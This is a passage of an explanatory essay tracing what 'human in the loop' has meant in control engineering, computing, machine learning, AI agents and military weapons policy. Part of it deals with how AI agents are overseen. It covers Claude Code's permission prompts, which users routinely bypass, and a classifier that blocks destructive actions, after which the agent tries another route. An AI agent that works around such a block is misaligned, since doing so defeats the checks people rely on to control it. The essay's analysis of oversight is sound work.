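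The alternative was a system that is stable by itself but lets the pilot monitor, adjust, command or interrupt it as he wishes. The pilot then takes part because the mission calls for it, rather than because the vehicle would tumble without him. He might, for example, provide load relief. When a rising booster meets the greatest aerodynamic pressure, the automatic controls may respond to the buffeting with steering commands that increase the strain on the structure. Because the moment is predictable, a pilot could reduce the strain by taking control for that period or offsetting the signals.

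Another of the pilot's jobs was to take over any part of the control system that failed. This is roughly what people now expect of a human overseer, and Smith found it troublesome. The pilot would need extensive displays to decide whether something had failed, work out what it was, and take control of that part. Designers could reduce the need for displays by having the system detect some of its own failures and hand control to the pilot automatically, but a person cannot adapt instantly to a loop he was not already controlling. Smith wrote that adjusting could take up to 15 to 30 seconds, which could be catastrophic in an emergency. A pilot who loses control will sometimes push the controls to their extremes, hoping to set up a pattern that he recognises, and Smith warned of "disaster" if this does not work.

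His answer was to have the pilot monitor or take part throughout the flight. He said the handover can succeed if the pilot has been performing the control actions in parallel with the automatic system. That condition is demanding, because the pilot has to do the machine's work to be ready to take over, and it removes much of the relief that Pedelty expected from automation.

### Simulation with a live operator

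Smith recommended that designers use the describing function for the cheap early analysis, then replace the formula with a trained person in a simulated cockpit. A computer calculates the vehicle's motion and drives the instruments and a moving platform, and test pilots fly each phase many times. They rate the controls from 1 (excellent) to 10 (catastrophic) on the Cooper scale, a forerunner of the Cooper-Harper scale. The controls must rate 3 or better in normal operation, but a rating as poor as 6 is acceptable if the equipment that helps to stabilise the vehicle fails. The engineers change the instruments and add stability until the ratings are good enough, and by then they also have a firm definition of the pilot's role.

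Geisler (1959), in *The Use of Man-Machine Simulation in the Design of Control Systems*, had already recommended simulation with live people to the US Air Force for designing systems long before anyone would use them, although his "control systems" were arrangements for planning and directing the Air Force's resources. Anderson and Fort date the use of "human in the loop" as a term for such simulations to 1988. Smith had already written in 1967 of simulation as a technique for "man in the loop" development. His phrase describes the control system under development, not the simulation, but the name could easily have passed from one to the other.

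In this sense, the person may have no role in the finished product. For example, a human-in-the-loop simulation of a car's brakes has a live driver during the test, but a buyer cannot infer from this who will supervise the brakes on the road.

A simulator also cannot reproduce weightlessness, and the pilot knows he is in no danger. Smith did not know how much the missing fear mattered. He reported satisfactory results from a narrow group of selected, trained and motivated subjects. He also noted that cockpits are expensive and that engineers tend to reuse old ones, which can make new systems resemble their predecessors.

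### From steering to supervising

Researchers on manual control were also turning to operators like Smith's systems manager. In their summary of a Los Angeles conference attended by about a hundred specialists, George Bekey and Roger Winblade reported that the emphasis had moved to discrete decisions since the previous meeting (NASA 1967). Describing functions were adequate where a person could correct almost continuously, but researchers knew much less about operators who face a hierarchy of decisions and act only now and then.

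Two talks at the conference described operators of this kind. John Lyman and Amos Freedy proposed an artificial arm that would carry out preprogrammed movements unless its wearer stopped them, an arrangement they called "inhibitory control". Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell discussed remote manipulators that a person could either operate directly or command through computer subroutines. They called the use of subroutines supervisory control.

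Sheridan's later definition became a standard one. Rahwan (2017) quotes it in *Society-in-the-Loop*: one or more operators "are intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer". The computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop" through effectors, such as motors or a mechanical hand, that act on whatever it is controlling. The computer senses, compares and corrects in this inner loop, while the person sets goals, watches the results and sets new goals in an outer loop that may repeat once a minute or once an hour.

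Distance is a good reason to have a computer close the fast loop while a person supervises, as the crossover model from the tracking experiments shows. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. Suppose an operator on Earth is steering a lunar vehicle that behaves like the steady-speed machine in McRuer and Krendel's data, for which people had an effective delay of 0.18 seconds and a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second. The total delay becomes about 2.8 seconds. To keep the same phase margin of 41°, the operator must lower the crossover frequency to about 0.3 radians per second, roughly a fifteenth of its original value. The vehicle would then follow only changes that take about twenty seconds or more to complete a cycle. If a computer on the vehicle closes the fast loop, the delay no longer threatens the vehicle's stability, and the operator can pick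 a rock to drive to and wait for the vehicle to get there.

Unlike the pilot of an unstable aircraft, a supervisor of this kind can also step away for a while without the machine going off course. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers concentrated first on displays and controls, then on models of the whole closed loop, including its human operator, and finally on computers that help operators decide and that carry out their decisions. According to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), automation had in fifteen years created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

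It was no longer obvious whether a supervisor was in the loop. The label had first referred to the person who closes the loop, but some writers now applied it to a person who watches a computer close it. By Pedelty's test, engineers have taken the supervisor out of the inner loop, because a machine now does the controlling. Rahwan, by contrast, uses "human in the loop" for the operator who handles supervision, exceptions, optimisation and maintenance in an automated process. Anderson and Fort found a 1998 text on space-station robots that still distinguished the two roles. In that text, a person who moved the robot with the help of algorithms was "in the loop", while a person monitoring a fully automated operation came under "automatic control".

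### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out a ten-level scale for describing how a person and a computer share a job. The title has "human", but the abstract still has "man-machine interaction". Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale in a form that many later writers have used. In outline, the scale runs as follows.

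| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows the suggestion or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Must approve before anything happens |
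| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | May veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Can find out by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program selects the event for reporting | May or may not find out |
| 10 | Selects and carries out actions without reference to the person | Nothing |

Levels 5, 6 and 7 are the important ones for understanding what a "human in the loop" can do. At level 5 the person must approve the action before it happens, while at level 6 she can only veto it. From level 7 upwards she has no say in the action, and the levels differ mainly in what she learns about it. In the most common policy usage, level 5 is "in the loop", level 6 is "on the loop", and the higher levels are "out of the loop".

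How useful the veto at level 6 is depends on how long the person has to use it. In the 1978 version, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the 2000 restatement allows only a "restricted time". A system that allows an hour for a veto and one that allows two seconds could both be at level 6, but two seconds may be too short for a person to read a screen and find a button.

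Charles Billings, who studied aircraft automation at NASA, made the same distinction between approval and veto in 1991, describing them as two styles of management. Under management by consent, the automation pursues its assigned goals but waits for the pilot's agreement before it begins a new phase of the flight or a critical procedure. Under management by exception, it goes ahead unless the pilot objects. For example, when an airliner reaches the point where it should begin to descend, it stays at cruising altitude under consent until the pilot agrees, but starts down under exception unless the pilot intervenes. Wilson and colleagues, in their account of Billings, note that management by consent has the advantage of requiring the pilot to be involved and therefore somewhat aware of what is going on.

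But waiting is not always safer. An aircraft that stays high because nobody pressed a button can overshoot its descent. A designer choosing between consent and exception has to ask whether it would be worse for the system to act when nobody is paying attention or to fail to act for that reason.

### Why one ladder was not enough

The ten levels combine several different distinctions in one scale. From level 1 to level 4, the computer offers progressively more definite advice. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does nothing, and levels 7 to 9 differ in reporting. These features can vary separately in a real machine. For instance, no level describes a computer that might act without warning but let the person halt the action halfway through.

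The scale also leaves out whether a person or a device does the monitoring. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, writing about cockpit automation in 1980, held that "automation of control and automation of monitoring are quite independent of one another" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). A pilot can fly by hand while a device sounds an alarm if the aircraft gets too low. An autopilot can fly while the pilot watches the instruments, or machines can do both jobs while the pilot waits for an alarm. The autopilot may have the same authority whether a pilot or a device does the monitoring, so its place on the scale would not change, but the pilot's readiness to take over could change a great deal. Smith's pilot was fit to take over because he had been monitoring actively, which a pilot who only waits for alarms does not do.

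Wilson and colleagues add that automating either job diverts information from the person to the machine, which can leave the person with a worse understanding of the situation.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens kept the idea of levels but applied it to four functions separately:

- acquiring information, as when sensors scan for other aircraft;
- analysing it, as when a computer predicts where those aircraft will be in two minutes;
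- selecting a decision, such as which way to turn;
- carrying out the action.

They pointed out that the ten levels mostly describe how far a computer has taken over the selection of decisions and actions. The four functions resemble the steps of Boyd's OODA loop. For example, two cockpits are both at level 5 if the computer in each recommends a turn to avoid a storm and the pilot must approve it. In one, the pilot also sees the radar picture. In the other, the computer gathers the weather reports, rates the danger, and displays only the recommended turn. If the computer has misjudged the storm, the pilot with the radar picture may notice. The other pilot can also refuse the turn but has no independent reason to do so.

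Birmingham and Taylor's quickened display is an older example of this. The equipment does part of the analysis, and the operator makes every control movement herself. She would be at level 1 on the ladder, where the computer gives no help.

A designer who uses the four functions gets a profile instead of a single number, for example high automation for acquiring and analysing information and low automation for deciding and acting. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each profile first by its effect on the people involved, including their workload, awareness of the situation and skills, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. This takes much more work than picking a level, and two designers could still weigh the same effects differently.

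Intermediate levels of automation were a response to the older practice of assigning each task either to the human or to the machine, as Pedelty did with routine and non-routine tasks. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes this as engineers' traditional approach. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can require the operator to do new work to coordinate with it, whereas the traditional approach assumes that a person who gives up one task will go on doing the others as before.

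Pedelty had foreseen at least one such change. The 1965 review urged NASA to begin measuring how people's performance deteriorates without practice. It gave the example of a crew that has to control re-entry after a very long voyage, and suggested that the crew might need a simulator on board.

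## Computing papers: the person as decision-maker, teacher and approver

In the tracking experiments, an extra 0.2 seconds of delay could bring an operator and a machine to the edge of instability. By contrast, someone planning next month's production on a computer can take an hour over the next step and lose only time, because the computer waits. Computing researchers of the 1960s wrote a good deal about people who make one decision at a time with a machine's help. Their early papers describe much of what "human in the loop" now means, but use different terms.

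### Dividing the work of thinking

In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of what he did at work. About 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of speech measurements into a comparable form, then needed a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He admitted that one subject, himself, was an inadequate sample, but the record suggested to him that a machine could do most of what he called thinking.

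*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a division of labour between people and computers. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle situations that are each very improbable but together come up too often for a designer to neglect. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, draw the graphs, and do the clerical work that fills the time between decisions. In a step that resembles modern approval, the operator might describe the relevant data only roughly, then confirm the selection when the computer presents it "for his approval".

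Licklider's paper refers to the "human operator" and borrows the idea of feedback from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, but it does not use the phrase "in the loop". He says that people travelling from Boston to Los Angeles keep reducing the distance they still have to go, rather than working out every turn beforehand. He thought people naturally work from goals like this, whereas a computer in 1960 needed someone to specify each step.

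Speed still mattered to him, though for different reasons than in gunnery. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and gets 47 seconds of calculation next week, after the battle is over. He also thought a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while waiting for one person, so he wanted many users to share it.

Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems that already existed. In some large computer-centred control systems, he wrote, the remaining people were "there more to help than to be helped". They mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called such systems semi-automatic and suggested the name "humanly extended machines". Pedelty's three steps, in which designers copy what the operator does and keep the operator only where the copy fails, would produce systems of this sort. A person and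 a computer exchange information both in these systems and in Licklider's partnership, and someone could now describe either as having a human in the loop.

He expected the partnership to be temporary. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

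### A planning terminal and a medical consultant

By 1968 the Westinghouse Electric Corporation had a working system of roughly this kind, an early example of what was later called a decision support system. Scott Morton and Stephens (1968), in *The Impact of Interactive Visual Display Systems on the Management Planning Process*, describe how managers in the company's laundry equipment division used a screen and a light pen to plan sales and production for the coming months. The computer supplied past sales, stock levels and a first forecast. The marketing manager knew about competitors and upcoming promotions, and the production manager knew about the factory and its workforce. They tried a plan, saw its consequences within about ten seconds, and tried another.

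The data were at least a week old, too old for a thermostat to use, but Scott Morton and Stephens considered them perfectly adequate for plans of this kind. The computer did have to reply quickly, so that waiting did not interrupt the manager's reasoning.

They list the manager as the first of the system's five components, ahead of the terminal, the central computer, the software and the data, much as an engineer might have listed the gunner as part of a gun mount. But they also call him "the creative component", since he suggests the solutions and the machine works them out. They don't use the phrase "in the loop" either. As evidence that the system helped, they report that managers tried many more solutions and spent less time arguing about likely effects. They don't compare the new plans with the old ones, so it is unclear whether the plans improved.

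Michael Scott Morton went on to explain, with Gorry, which decisions a manager should keep (*A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton, 1971). They call a decision structured if someone can write down rules for finding the problem, generating solutions and choosing among them, and a computer can take over such a decision. An unstructured decision, such as whether to buy another company, needs a manager's judgment. For decisions in between, a computer can handle some of those three steps.

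The boundary between human and automated decisions moves over time. Well-paid middle managers once handled stock reordering, but by 1971 a formula did it better on average for standard items. Gorry and Morton did not expect managers to run out of work, because there would always be more unsolved problems. Even so, as in Pedelty's account, a person keeps a particular decision only until somebody can write rules for it.

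A well-known medical program that only gave advice was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics for serious infections. It held several hundred if-then rules, most with a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. A doctor answered its questions about the patient, and the program recommended drugs and doses. The doctor could also ask why the program needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. MYCIN could not administer drugs, so its recommendations had no effect unless the doctor acted on them. The program never entered routine clinical use.

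Shortliffe's 1976 book about the program is titled *Computer-Based Medical Consultations*. In a hospital, a consulted specialist advises and the doctor in charge of the patient decides, so a medical reader would understand from the word "consultations" that the doctor has the final say.

MYCIN also depended on the specialists who supplied the knowledge in its rules. They influenced every recommendation, but they did not need to see the patient or know that anyone had asked for advice. In machine learning, "human in the loop" very often means someone who, like these specialists, supplies knowledge to a system without needing to take part in its individual decisions.

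### Teaching by labelling

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules that someone has written out. Often the examples need labels, such as "cat" or "fraudulent", and somebody has to supply them. If labels are expensive, it makes sense to request only the most informative ones. Researchers call this active learning, and Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, treat it as a standard form of human-in-the-loop machine learning. It usually goes like this:

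1. The model makes a prediction for every unlabelled case and estimates how likely it is to be right.
2. The program selects a case about which the model is very uncertain.
3. A person labels that case.
4. The program retrains the model with the new label included, and returns to step 1.

Suppose a factory has thousands of photographs of bottles, each with at most one scratch, and an inspector who rejects any bottle whose scratch is too long. Her limit is 4.7 mm, but she has never measured it. The model starts with two labels from her, "accept" for a bottle with no scratch and "reject" for one with an 8 mm scratch. Its estimate of the chance of rejection rises evenly from 0% at the longest scratch she has accepted to 100% at the shortest she has rejected. The model is therefore most uncertain halfway between them, where the estimate is 50%.

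| Scratch in the selected photo | Inspector's label | Where her limit must lie | Model's estimate that she would reject a 5.2 mm scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None selected yet | – | 0 to 8 mm | 65% |
| 4 mm | Accept | 4 to 8 mm | 30% |
| 6 mm | Reject | 4 to 6 mm | 60% |
| 5 mm | Reject | 4 to 5 mm | 100% |

Each label halves the range. After ten labels it would be less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide, if suitable photographs exist. Ten photographs picked at random would leave a range of about 1.3 mm on average, assuming scratch sizes and possible limits are evenly spread.

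The last column shows what happens to a bottle that the inspector never sees. Her three answers determine the outcome, and she can't object to it. If the factory then installs the model on the production line, the line will keep rejecting such bottles without her. She was part of a loop during training, but that loop corrected the model.

She can also teach this simple program the wrong limit. If she carelessly rejects the 4 mm scratch in the first round, it will look for her limit only below 4 mm. She will then accept every scratch it shows her, so it will settle on 4 mm, and the line will throw away every bottle with a scratch between 4 and 4.7 mm. A program designed to allow for mistakes would sometimes repeat a question, which would require extra labels. This problem matters in practice because the cases that are difficult for the model are often difficult for people too.

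Natarajan and colleagues object that active learning assumes people are happy to serve as efficient labelling machines. Other methods let experts contribute more of what they know, such as by breaking a problem into parts or stating rules that the model should respect, much as MYCIN's specialists did. In every case, designers have to consider how far to trust the teacher, who may be biased or may deliberately give the model bad advice.

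### Teaching by preference

For some tasks, such as writing a sympathetic letter, people cannot easily label a reply as correct, but most can say which of two letters they prefer. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use such choices in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A person sees two replies to the same request, A and B, and picks the better one. After collecting many choices, the developers train a second program, the reward model, to give each reply a score from which they can predict what people will choose. A common formula is

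probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. When a rater chooses B, training adjusts the reward model to raise B's score relative to A's, which also shifts the scores of similar replies. The developers then train the language model to produce replies with high scores. The reward model can score far more replies than any group of people could read. Pedelty's ideal learning machine, which would earn rewards for predicting an operator's next action, anticipated part of this method.

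Preference rating fits the machine-learning sense of "human in the loop" because people's judgments go back into training, even when the program does not select the comparisons it is most uncertain about. A rater who prefers a cautious answer about drug doses in March may, along with thousands of other raters, make the model more cautious for every user in October. But she will not see those later answers, and she cannot stop a dangerous one. A company that advertises a "human in the loop" because people rated its training data has not told its customers whether anyone checks the answers they receive.

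### Who has help from whom

Natarajan and colleagues think many systems are wrongly labelled "human in the loop", because the person makes the decisions and the program assists. They compare two cases. In the first, a program recommends videos, and a person corrects it when something unsuitable appears. The program takes the correction into account and continues to decide what to show. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a painful knee, and a program suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may keep the prescription because the pain is acute and has to come first, or change it because she hadn't known about the diabetes.

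In both cases, the person and the program exchange information, but the program decides which videos to show, while the physician decides what to prescribe. The physician could also treat the patient without the program. Natarajan and colleagues would keep "human in the loop" for the video system and call the physician's arrangement "AI in the loop".

Their main practical reason is that the two systems need different tests. Developers can reasonably judge the video system by how often its recommendations are right. A program that gives a physician accurate warnings may still be useless if she already knows everything it tells her, or ignores it. To evaluate it, someone has to compare how patients fare with and without it, which is much more work. The systems also differ in who or what has to be trusted. Designers of the video system need to know whether to believe the person giving feedback,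 while the physician needs to know whether to believe the program, so an explanation is more useful to her.

This terminology clashes with the policy usage, in which the system waits for the person's command or approval. For Natarajan and colleagues, a human in the loop helps a program that makes the decisions itself. Licklider drew much the same distinction in 1960, between computers that help people think and people who fill the gaps in automation. Natarajan and colleagues support their proposal with arguments and examples but do not count mislabelled systems, so their claim that many published systems are mislabelled is an impression of their field.

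They give fraud detection, in which a program flags suspicious transactions and humans confirm them, as an example of human in the loop. Suppose a bank's program screens 100,000 card payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. It flags 200 payments, including 80 of the fraudulent ones. An analyst examines each flagged payment, and the bank blocks only those she confirms are fraudulent.

Like the physician, the analyst has the final say on the 200 flagged payments, so this part of the system looks like AI in the loop if the test is who decides. But the program alone lets the other 99,800 payments through, and even an analyst who makes no mistakes will miss 20 frauds because she never sees them. Each label is correct for some of the day's decisions. Natarajan and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that the two types are often nested and that zooming in or out changes the classification.

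Their other test, whether the activity could go on without the program, is clearer here. The physician could carry on alone. The analyst could still investigate complaints, but she could not screen 100,000 payments a day, so she depends on the program to choose what she looks at. That supports their classification of the system as a whole. It also suggests that it is useful to ask which cases any reviewer never sees.

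### Agents that stop for permission

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by using tools. It may edit files, send messages, run commands or make purchases, and it chooses many of the intermediate steps itself. In writing about agents, "human in the loop" commonly means that the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but one person may now be asked for hundreds of these approvals in an afternoon.

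Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, observe that people use "human in the loop" for active learning, training on human feedback and approval steps. They also think agents blur the line between AI in the loop and human in the loop. A program may begin by assisting a person who makes all the decisions, then gain the ability to act, and eventually notify the person only about exceptions.

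One proposal is to move approvals out of individual programs and into a shared service. The organisation specifies when an agent must stop, who must answer, what kind of answer is needed and where the request goes. Suppose a company has set a refund limit of £500, and an agent handling customer complaints proposes a refund of £4,000. The agent sends the service a description of the task, the proposed payment and its confidence. The service identifies the responsible manager and sends her a message. She might approve or reject the payment, or supply a missing fact, and the agent then continues or changes course. For a less risky action, the company may want her only to monitor.

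Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate those approvals. This is sensible only if people are still reading the requests. If they have stopped, the repeated approvals are evidence that the check has failed, and the organisation will be using that evidence to justify removing it.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings required the user's approval for every file write and every bash command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). The company described this as safe but said it kept people from starting a large task and walking away.

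Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about bash commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Someone who looked only at the default settings would have described even these sessions as having a human in the loop.

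Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The rate alone does not prove this, but the company also ran a drill with planted errors, like those in the EDPS checklist. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and, once in each session, replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests.

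These are the company's own numbers, published to support a change in its product. The testers were working on other people's code and may have cared less than they would with their own, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Even if developers at work caught dangerous commands three times as often, most would still get through.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several of its subscription plans. A second program, a classifier, now checks each action before it runs and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually tries another way or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve every action. In the company's test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The company still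 advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to systems in live use.

The user, who once approved each action, now reviews only the difficult ones that the program flags. This is Billings's management by exception, with a machine deciding what counts as an exception. On the company's evidence, the change may well make these sessions safer, but it also leaves the user much less aware of what the agent is doing between interruptions.

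The same users behave quite differently when Claude Code shows them a plan before starting work, rejecting 39% of plans. A developer may struggle to judge the hundredth command in a long series, but she knows what she wanted built and can compare the plan with that. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, because no work has gone into it yet, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

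Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, offer a way to think about this difference using control engineering. They describe the person and the AI system as coupled control loops, each with an input, a reference (the desired state) and an output, and they object to reducing "human-in-the-loop" to a static checkpoint. In one example, a program predicts from health data what resources an emergency patient will need, but the staff know that the patient does not speak the local language and will need more. The staff improve the input before there is a recommendation to approve. They present the model as a design framework that still needs testing. In the model's terms, a developer who rejects a plan is correcting the reference, while a developer who answers a permission request can only let an output through or stop it.

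## Military and diplomatic documents: the person who authorises force

A gunner who fires an early wire-guided missile works in a loop much like the one in the Iowa tracking experiments, except that her corrections travel down a wire that unspools behind the missile. With a laser-guided weapon, she holds a laser spot on the target and the weapon steers towards it. In both cases she can divert the weapon almost until impact, for example into an empty field if a bus pulls up beside the target.

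A missile with its own seeker closes that loop without her, so her part ends at launch. Some designers later put a person back in the loop. The US Navy's SLAM-ER missile sends pictures from its nose to an aircrew, who can correct its aim in flight. The Navy calls this "man-in-the-loop" control.

The gunner who guides a missile by wire both steers it and decides whether to go on with the attack. Engineers who spoke of a person in the loop meant the steering, while military and diplomatic writers usually mean the decision. Brian Burridge, a senior British air force officer, used the term in this second sense in a 2003 article on drones that DiNapoli quotes. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to assess proportionality by weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Burridge expected the person at the end of the chain to make the last such assessment, and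 he did not want to take "those who wrestle with ambiguity" out of the loop.

### The Air Force's 2009 plan

The US Air Force's civilian and military heads approved its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) that June, according to the service's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). The plan predicted, "Increasingly humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", as quoted in Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*. People would monitor certain decisions while the aircraft carried them out. According to Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009), artificial intelligence would let an aircraft make combat decisions "within legal and policy constraints" without necessarily needing human input. People would program it according to "human intent" and keep the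 authority and ability to override it.

The planners also expected an aircraft of 2047 to observe, evaluate and act within micro- or nanoseconds, which is hard to reconcile with the override. Operators in the tracking experiments needed about 0.2 seconds, or 200,000 microseconds, to respond to an error on a screen. A supervisor could not veto a decision that was over before she saw it, though she could call off the aircraft's mission or prevent its next attack.

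The Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector* in February 2014, but its officers kept using the distinction. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, who was responsible for the service's remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, talks of taking the man "out of the loop" and putting him "on the loop". He meant that one pilot should oversee a fleet of small drones, because the Air Force could not keep having people fly each Predator by hand. A person would still decide on airstrikes, although someone who read only the words "out of the loop" could easily think Baker wanted to automate that decision too.

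### Human Rights Watch's three classes

In *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012, the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch made the three prepositions into classes of robotic weapon. DiNapoli quotes the definitions:

- Human-in-the-loop weapons can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command".
- Human-on-the-loop weapons do so under the oversight of an operator "who can override the robots' actions".
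- Human-out-of-the-loop weapons can do so "without any human input or interaction".

Human Rights Watch wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons. Its definition included out-of-the-loop weapons and any on-the-loop weapons with supervision so limited that the human was out of the loop in practice. Without the second group, a manufacturer could have kept a weapon out of the proposed ban by adding a stop button, even if the operator had no time to use it.

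The definitions are less clear about how much a single "human command" can cover. In 2022 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, described a plan for unmanned aircraft to accompany a fighter, whose pilot would be "calling plays" for the formation like an American football coach. If calling a play counts as a command, these aircraft have a human in the loop. But Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, said in 2018 that a person who gives only the initial order is "out of the loop".

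### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a directive on autonomy in weapons, dates from the same month as *Losing Humanity*. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". This central clause does not mention a loop. The department kept the clause, with one small change of verb, in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023).

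The clause can't mean that a person will approve each strike. The department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If appropriate judgment always included approving each target, no weapon that worked as defined could comply, and the department would have had little reason to write rules for testing and using such weapons.

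A commander can exercise judgment before the weapon has found anything to attack. Suppose a ship's captain expects a missile attack. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 6 km away will arrive in 20 seconds. If ten missiles arrive together, an operator who has to approve each shot has two seconds for each. So the captain checks that there are no airliners nearby, sets the guns to fire automatically at anything that flies fast and low towards the ship, and has an operator watch, ready to stop them. The captain has judged where, when and against what the guns may fire, but nobody approves individual shots. The Patriot air defence system has an automatic mode for similar reasons.

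Suppose a commander sends a flying munition to search a hundred square kilometres for six hours and attack any tank it finds. She has also chosen a place, a time and a kind of target. But by the fifth hour, the tank crews may have surrendered or a line of refugees may be passing them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the general point that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Whether the commander's judgment at launch was enough depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which the directive does not define.

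The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if, once activated, it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a particular tank is semi-autonomous because an operator selected the tank, even though nobody steers the missile after launch.

The rest of the directive consists largely of procedures. Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, and the armed forces must work out training and tactics for each system. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The US Department of Defense also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. These checks are useful, but most of them happen months or years before an attack, so they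 can show that a weapon usually recognises tanks but not who will be standing next to a tank when the weapon is used.

The directive also leaves out mines, although Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, in Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, calls an anti-personnel mine autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. The directive binds only the Department of Defense. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to the police and border agencies.

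When the US Department of Defense revised the directive in 2023, an official told reporters that the update was "a clarification, not a major change", according to the department's own report. The revision clarified which weapons need the extra senior review. Critics had hoped the department would also explain its central phrase, but the Arms Control Association noted that the new version again did not clarify "appropriate levels", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity.

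American diplomats defended the vagueness to the UN's expert group in 2018. They said that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that an automated function may sometimes hit a military target more accurately, with less danger to civilians, than a person could by hand. That is a fair reason not to write one level into a directive, but it does not explain why the department could not list the factors that should raise or lower the level, such as how long the weapon searches, how large an area it covers and whether civilians live there.

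### What officials have told the public

The clause gives officials a lot of latitude, so their statements about the loop have differed. DiNapoli collects several. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the defence of North American airspace, told a Senate committee that the military had to get away from "human in the loop", or sometimes "the human is the loop", and move to "human on the loop". He wanted machines to do what they could do faster, freeing people for the decisions they had to make on ethical and moral grounds. He was describing a whole chain of decisions, from detecting a threat to responding, and did not say which ones a machine should make.

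A year later Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that the rules of engagement still required a human in the loop. "We don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop," he said. Small drones attack quickly and in numbers, so one might expect the military to give up individual approval early in this field.

In 2024, Craig Martell, the department's chief digital and AI officer, asked about a much larger class of decisions: "Will there always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision?" He said he no longer thought this was possible.

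These statements are compatible with one another and with the directive. Pelini described rules of engagement, which commanders issue for particular forces and operations and can revise without changing the directive. Those rules may require approval of each shot even though the directive does not. O'Shaughnessy said what he wanted, and Martell said what he thought feasible. A citizen who heard only Pelini could reasonably but wrongly conclude that US policy forbids weapons that fire without approval.

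### Meaningful human control

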